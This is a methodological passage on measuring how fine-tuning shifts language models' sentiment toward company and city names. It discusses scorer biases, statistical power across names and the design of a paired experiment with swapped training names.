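A scorer can also be better at recognising praise than criticism. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)*, a 2026 paper on measuring attitudes to social groups, gives TextBlob's accuracy on movie reviews as about 75%. Health forum posts are harder to score. In *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health*, Li, Karampatakis and colleagues (2025) had five experts label 400 posts from two online communities for people with lung conditions. The counts below follow from their figures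 for the asthma community.

| Experts' label | Posts | TextBlob agreed | GPT-4.1 agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 105 | 75 | 93 |
| Negative | 54 | 18 | 46 |
| Neutral | 41 | 11 | 28 |

(Li and colleagues print the same TextBlob figures for the other community, probably by mistake, since they don't fit its counts.)

TextBlob identified 71% of the positive posts but only 33% of the negative ones. A scorer with this bias would detect most of a rise in sentiment toward companies but miss much of a fall in sentiment toward cities. The bias probably isn't the main reason the negative sentiment didn't extend to unseen cities, though, because the same scorer detected a steady fall for seen cities. Subject matter also affects scoring, since blunt complaints about food are easier to score than a patient's account of an illness.

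### Scorers aimed at a name

Two kinds of model can rate a text's attitude toward a particular name. One is a smaller model trained on sentences that people have labelled for sentiment toward a marked target. The other is a general language model that is given the text and the name. Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Errors Is Not Enough*, compared the two on news articles, with Google's open model Gemma 3 27B as the general model. They scored both with macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each sentiment label and then averages over the labels, with 100 as a perfect score.

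| News articles | Trained scorer | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| English | 82.1 | 76.7 |
| Serbian, Croatian, Bosnian | 82.6 | 59.7 |
| Slovenian, first dataset | 74.5 | 42.6 |
| Slovenian, second dataset | 59.9 | 49.2 |

The trained scorer won every time, though only narrowly in English. But Kuila and Sarkar (2024), in *Deciphering Political Entity Sentiment in News with Large Language Models*, found that language models beat fine-tuned versions of BERT on political news. The better choice therefore seems to depend on the text and the models. Sentences about juicy banks are unlike anything in either study, so a researcher should have people label a few hundred of the fine-tuned model's own outputs before trusting any scorer on the rest.

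Language-model judges have another problem, which is that their verdict can change with the name. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences and asked seven models for the sentiment toward each politician. They chose sentences that made sense with any name, so the answer should never have changed. They measured how much it did with

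$$IC = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} H(Y_i)$$

where $m$ is the number of sentences, $Y_i$ is the collection of labels that sentence $i$ received across all the names, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how mixed the labels are. If a sentence gets the same label with every name, $H$ is 0. If 80% of the names get "positive" and 20% get "neutral", it is 0.72 bits. Every model was inconsistent in all six languages tested, and the larger models showed stronger political biases than smaller ones from the same families.

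Comparing the same name before and after fine-tuning removes a constant bias in the judge. It doesn't remove a bias that depends on the text, such as when a judge scores sentences about Nike too favorably only if they are ambiguous. *Uncovering Political Bias in Emotion Inference Models* (2024) recommends word lists as a more neutral alternative, for a similar reason. Word lists would avoid the judge's bias about particular names, but they can't identify which name a sentence is about.

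Hiding the name is a better remedy. Bonev, Ramírez-Sánchez and Ortiz Rojas did this in *Statistical sentiment analysis performance in Opinum* (2013), where they trained a classifier on Spanish customers' opinions of banks and loans. They replaced names with placeholders because the classifier might otherwise learn that one bank is good and another bad, and then score the bank instead of the opinion. A judge can likewise rate the attitude to "ENTITY" without knowing whether that is Nike or Parkville. The rest of the text may still reveal the name, as any mention of sneakers would for Nike, but this is less likely for an obscure town.

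### Six names are six observations

Susaiyah and colleagues tested six unseen cities. A thousand continuations for each would give 6,000 texts, but the sample would still be only six cities. If those six happen to be unusual, generating more text about them would make the estimates for those cities more precise without showing whether the result holds for others.

Psychologists call this error, which Clark described in 1973, the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy: treating the particular words in an experiment as if they were all the words that matter. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found a modern example in a well-known test of mathematical reasoning. Mirzadeh and colleagues had written 50 variants of each of 100 school maths questions, changing the names and numbers, and reported that language models did worse on the variants.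 Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of the models with a method that allows for differences in difficulty between the original questions. Even with 5,000 variants, only 8 models showed a significant change.

For sentiment, the uncertainty of an average change over $K$ names, with $n$ continuations of each name from each model, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{names}}^2}{K} + \frac{2\,\sigma_{\text{texts}}^2}{K\,n}}$$

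where $\sigma_{\text{names}}$ is how much the true change varies from name to name and $\sigma_{\text{texts}}$ is how much single texts vary. The 2 is there because each change is a difference between two averages. More continuations shrink only the second term.

The changes for the six unseen cities have a standard deviation of 0.056. If single texts vary by 0.4 and each average comes from 1,000 of them, about 0.053 of that is real variation between cities. The formula then gives:

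| Names | Continuations per name | Total per model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 0.023 |
| 6 | 10,000 | 60,000 | 0.022 |
| 60 | 100 | 6,000 | 0.010 |

Ten times as much text about the same six cities hardly reduces the error, while spreading the original amount over 60 cities more than halves it. Treating the 6,000 texts as independent observations would give an error of 0.007, about a third of the true error, and could easily lead someone to mistake chance differences between cities for an effect of the training.

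A test also needs more than one continuation per name. With only one, most of the apparent difference between Brooklyn and Parkville would be chance. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticises studies that take one output as typical of a prompt, because variation between outputs from the same prompt then looks like an effect of the prompt's wording.

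Training runs need repeating for the same reason. If chance in one run makes a model slightly more negative about all cities, every city in the test will show the shift, and adding more cities won't reveal that it arose by chance.

### What the correlations leave out

Susaiyah and colleagues' other main evidence is the correlation between sentiment and the polarisation proportion $p$. If sentiment rose in equal steps as $p$ went from 0 to 1, the correlation would be +1 whether sentiment rose from 0.100 to 0.104 or from -0.4 to +0.4. Readers would need the slope to tell which had happened.

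A model can show a high correlation without reproducing the proportions in its training data. OPT has the highest correlation in the study, +0.99 for seen companies. Susaiyah and colleagues write that OPT and GPT-Neo did well at the two extremes but, unlike GPT-2, did not preserve the proportions continuously.

Whether a correlation is significant also depends on how many values of $p$ went into it, which the paper's text doesn't state. According to UConn's *r Critical Value Table*, a correlation from five points must exceed 0.88 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. With eleven points, 0.60 is enough.

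| | GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT | Significant with five values | Significant with eleven values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen companies | +0.89, +0.88, +0.79 | GPT-2, and GPT-Neo at the borderline | all three |
| Unseen cities | +0.64, +0.72, +0.49 | none | GPT-2 and GPT-Neo |

So with five values, the rise for unseen cities could easily be chance, and the evidence for unseen companies is thinner than the large correlations suggest. (It helps that all three models agree, although they trained on the same kind of altered reviews.)

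The puzzle about cities doesn't depend on their rise being real, however. It depends on their failure to mirror the companies, which can be tested separately. The usual method converts each correlation $r$ to

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ points. In GPT-2, the mirror image of the companies' +0.89 would be -0.89, or $z = -1.42$. The cities' +0.64 is $z = 0.76$. With five points each, the difference of 2.18 has a standard error of 1, so it is a little over two standard errors. It is 2.3 in GPT-Neo and 1.6 in OPT. The method is rough with so few points, but even on the least favourable assumption about their number, chance is not a comfortable explanation for the difference between cities and companies.

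### Swapping names and inventing them

Swapping one word in an otherwise identical prompt, as in the comparison of "baker" with "accountant", isolates that word's effect on sentiment.

Huang and colleagues compared the whole spread of scores as well as the averages, using a measure called the Wasserstein-1 distance. For scores from 0 to 1, it is

$$W_1 = \text{average over } \tau \text{ of } \left|P(S > \tau) - P(\tilde{S} > \tau)\right|$$

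where $S$ and $\tilde{S}$ are the scores after the two prompts and $\tau$ runs over every threshold from 0 to 1. For "baker" and "accountant" in GPT-2, the distance was 0.13.

The distance between the two models' score distributions can reveal a change that the average hides. Suppose the base model always writes text about Pearl City that scores 0.5, while the fine-tuned model writes praise that scores 0.9 half the time and criticism that scores 0.1 the other half. The average is still 0.5, but the distance is 0.4. Training on a mixture of praise and criticism could well produce this kind of change. The distance is best used alongside the average, because it doesn't show whether sentiment rose or fell, and random variation alone makes it larger than zero.

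Swapping "Pearl City" for "Nike" shows that the name matters, but not which of its properties does, because the two names differ in category, fame and length, and only one contains the word "City". The difference in sentiment between them may also come from pretraining.

Invented names remove most of that history. *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?* (2025) combines 15 consonants and 4 vowels into 3,600 possible two-syllable words, then removes any that appear in pronunciation dictionaries for English, French, Japanese or Korean, which leaves 3,108. If the pretraining corpus is public, searching it would catch others already in use as surnames or brands.

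Such names aren't perfectly neutral. The same paper draws on ratings in which people associated certain sounds with certain meanings. *Pseudowords as probes*, a 2026 paper on invented words, finds that language models are much less sensitive than people to the parts of such words, which is encouraging. But when Elbouanani and colleagues replaced politicians' names with plausible fictional ones, the models' judgments became more consistent but not fully consistent.

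An invented name also has no category until the prompt gives it one, so a researcher could keep the name and change the category, which is impossible with real names. For example, one prompt could mention "the city of Fothay" and another "the company Fothay". If fine-tuning creates a difference in sentiment between the two, the name can't be the cause.

This would be strong evidence that the model had attached sentiment to a category, provided the fine-tuning text never used the words "city" and "company". It wouldn't show that the model extends the sentiment to Parkville when nothing in the prompt identifies Parkville as a town, because testing that requires real names.

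### An experiment that could decide

The most useful improvement to the experiment would be to train models in pairs. One model in each pair would be trained on praise of companies and criticism of cities, and the other on the same sentences with the two lists of names swapped. The corpus should contain equal amounts of praise and criticism, equal numbers of companies and cities, and the same number of mentions of each name. Names that the base model barely knows should make up the same share of both categories, so that the models can't learn to associate obscurity with criticism.

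For any city $e$, let $s_+(e)$ be its average sentiment in the model that learned to praise cities and $s_-(e)$ its average in the model that learned to criticise them. Two quantities then separate the effects:

$$C(e) = \frac{s_+(e) - s_-(e)}{2} \qquad\qquad T(e) = \frac{s_+(e) + s_-(e)}{2} - s_{\text{base}}(e)$$

$C$ is the part of the change that switches sign when the training switches from praise to criticism, and $T$ is the part that stays the same. Suppose Pearl City scores 0.17 in the base model, 0.30 after praise of cities and 0.10 after criticism. Then $C$ is 0.10 and $T$ is 0.03. A general tone shift affects only $T$, because it cancels out of $C$.

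The test should cover names that appear in the fine-tuning data, well-known and obscure names that don't, and invented names with a stated category. It should sort the names absent from fine-tuning by how often they appear in the pretraining data and how the model completes prompts like "Parkville is a".

The test also needs a third category that the training text never mentions. Cities and companies both replace foods in the altered reviews, so $T$ could rise for both because the model has learned to write about them as dishes. Stars would be safer than rivers, because rivers are places, like cities. If $T$ also changes for Sirius and Vega, the shift is general.

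| What fine-tuning changed | $C$ for seen names | $C$ for well-known unseen names | $C$ for obscure unseen names | $C$ for invented names with a stated category | $T$ for stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment tied to the name | positive | zero | zero | zero | zero |
| Sentiment tied to the category | positive | positive | positive | positive | zero |
| Sentiment tied to the category, but only where the model recognises a member | positive | positive | small or zero | positive | zero |
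| General tone | zero | zero | zero | zero | not zero |

Real results would probably combine several rows, and the sizes of $C$ and $T$ would show the proportions. A general standard of judgement, which Parikh's brand results suggest, would produce a different pattern, with $C$ near zero but $T$ positive for some names and negative for others.

Half of the pairs should train on, say, 5 names from each category and half on 500, with the same total number of sentences. In the calculation with shared and individual parts, where the individual part has ten times the weight, the effect on unseen names would be 33% of the effect on seen names when training on 5 names per category, and 98% when training on 500. If sentiment is tied strictly to names, there should be no effect on unseen names in either case.

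Each pair of runs should start from a different random seed and hold out different names. Over several pairs, many cities would be seen in one run and unseen in another, so the comparison wouldn't depend on seen and unseen cities being alike. Five pairs with few names and five with many would take 20 training runs. Susaiyah and colleagues needed about 20 minutes per training pass on one modest graphics card, or ten hours for a model's 30 passes. At that rate, 20 small models would take about 200 hours.

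If the model extended the learned sentiment to unseen cities in this balanced version, the researchers could restore the imbalances of the 2023 corpus one at a time to find out which had prevented this. If the model extended it to well-known cities but not obscure ones, the cause would more likely be whether the model recognizes a city.

### How many names it needs

The number of names required depends on the smallest change worth detecting, $\delta$, and on how much the change varies between names, $\sigma$. For an 80% chance of detecting a change at the 5% significance level,

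$$K \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

The changes in the 2023 study had a standard deviation of 0.056 for unseen cities and 0.11 for unseen companies. Detecting a change of 0.05 would therefore take about 10 cities or 38 companies, and the usual correction for small samples adds two to each number. Without that correction, the study's six cities were enough to reliably detect a fall of about 0.064, and its six companies were enough to detect a rise of about 0.13.

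Comparing two groups takes more names because both averages are uncertain. To detect a difference of 0.05 between well-known and obscure cities, each group would need about 20 names at the smaller spread and 76 at the larger.

Both spreads are estimates from six names, so the true spread for cities could plausibly be from 0.035 to 0.14. At 0.14, even the simplest test would need about 60 names. A pilot run would narrow this range and show how much $C$ varies between names, which may differ from how much a simple change from the base model varies.

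The number of unseen names tested matters most for the view that sentiment stays with the trained names, because that view predicts no change in unseen ones. Finding no significant change in six cities is weak support for it. With 38 names and a standard deviation of 0.11, the 95% interval would extend about 0.035 to either side of the average, so an observed average of zero would rule out a true average change as large as 0.05. Testing another 32 towns requires no further training.
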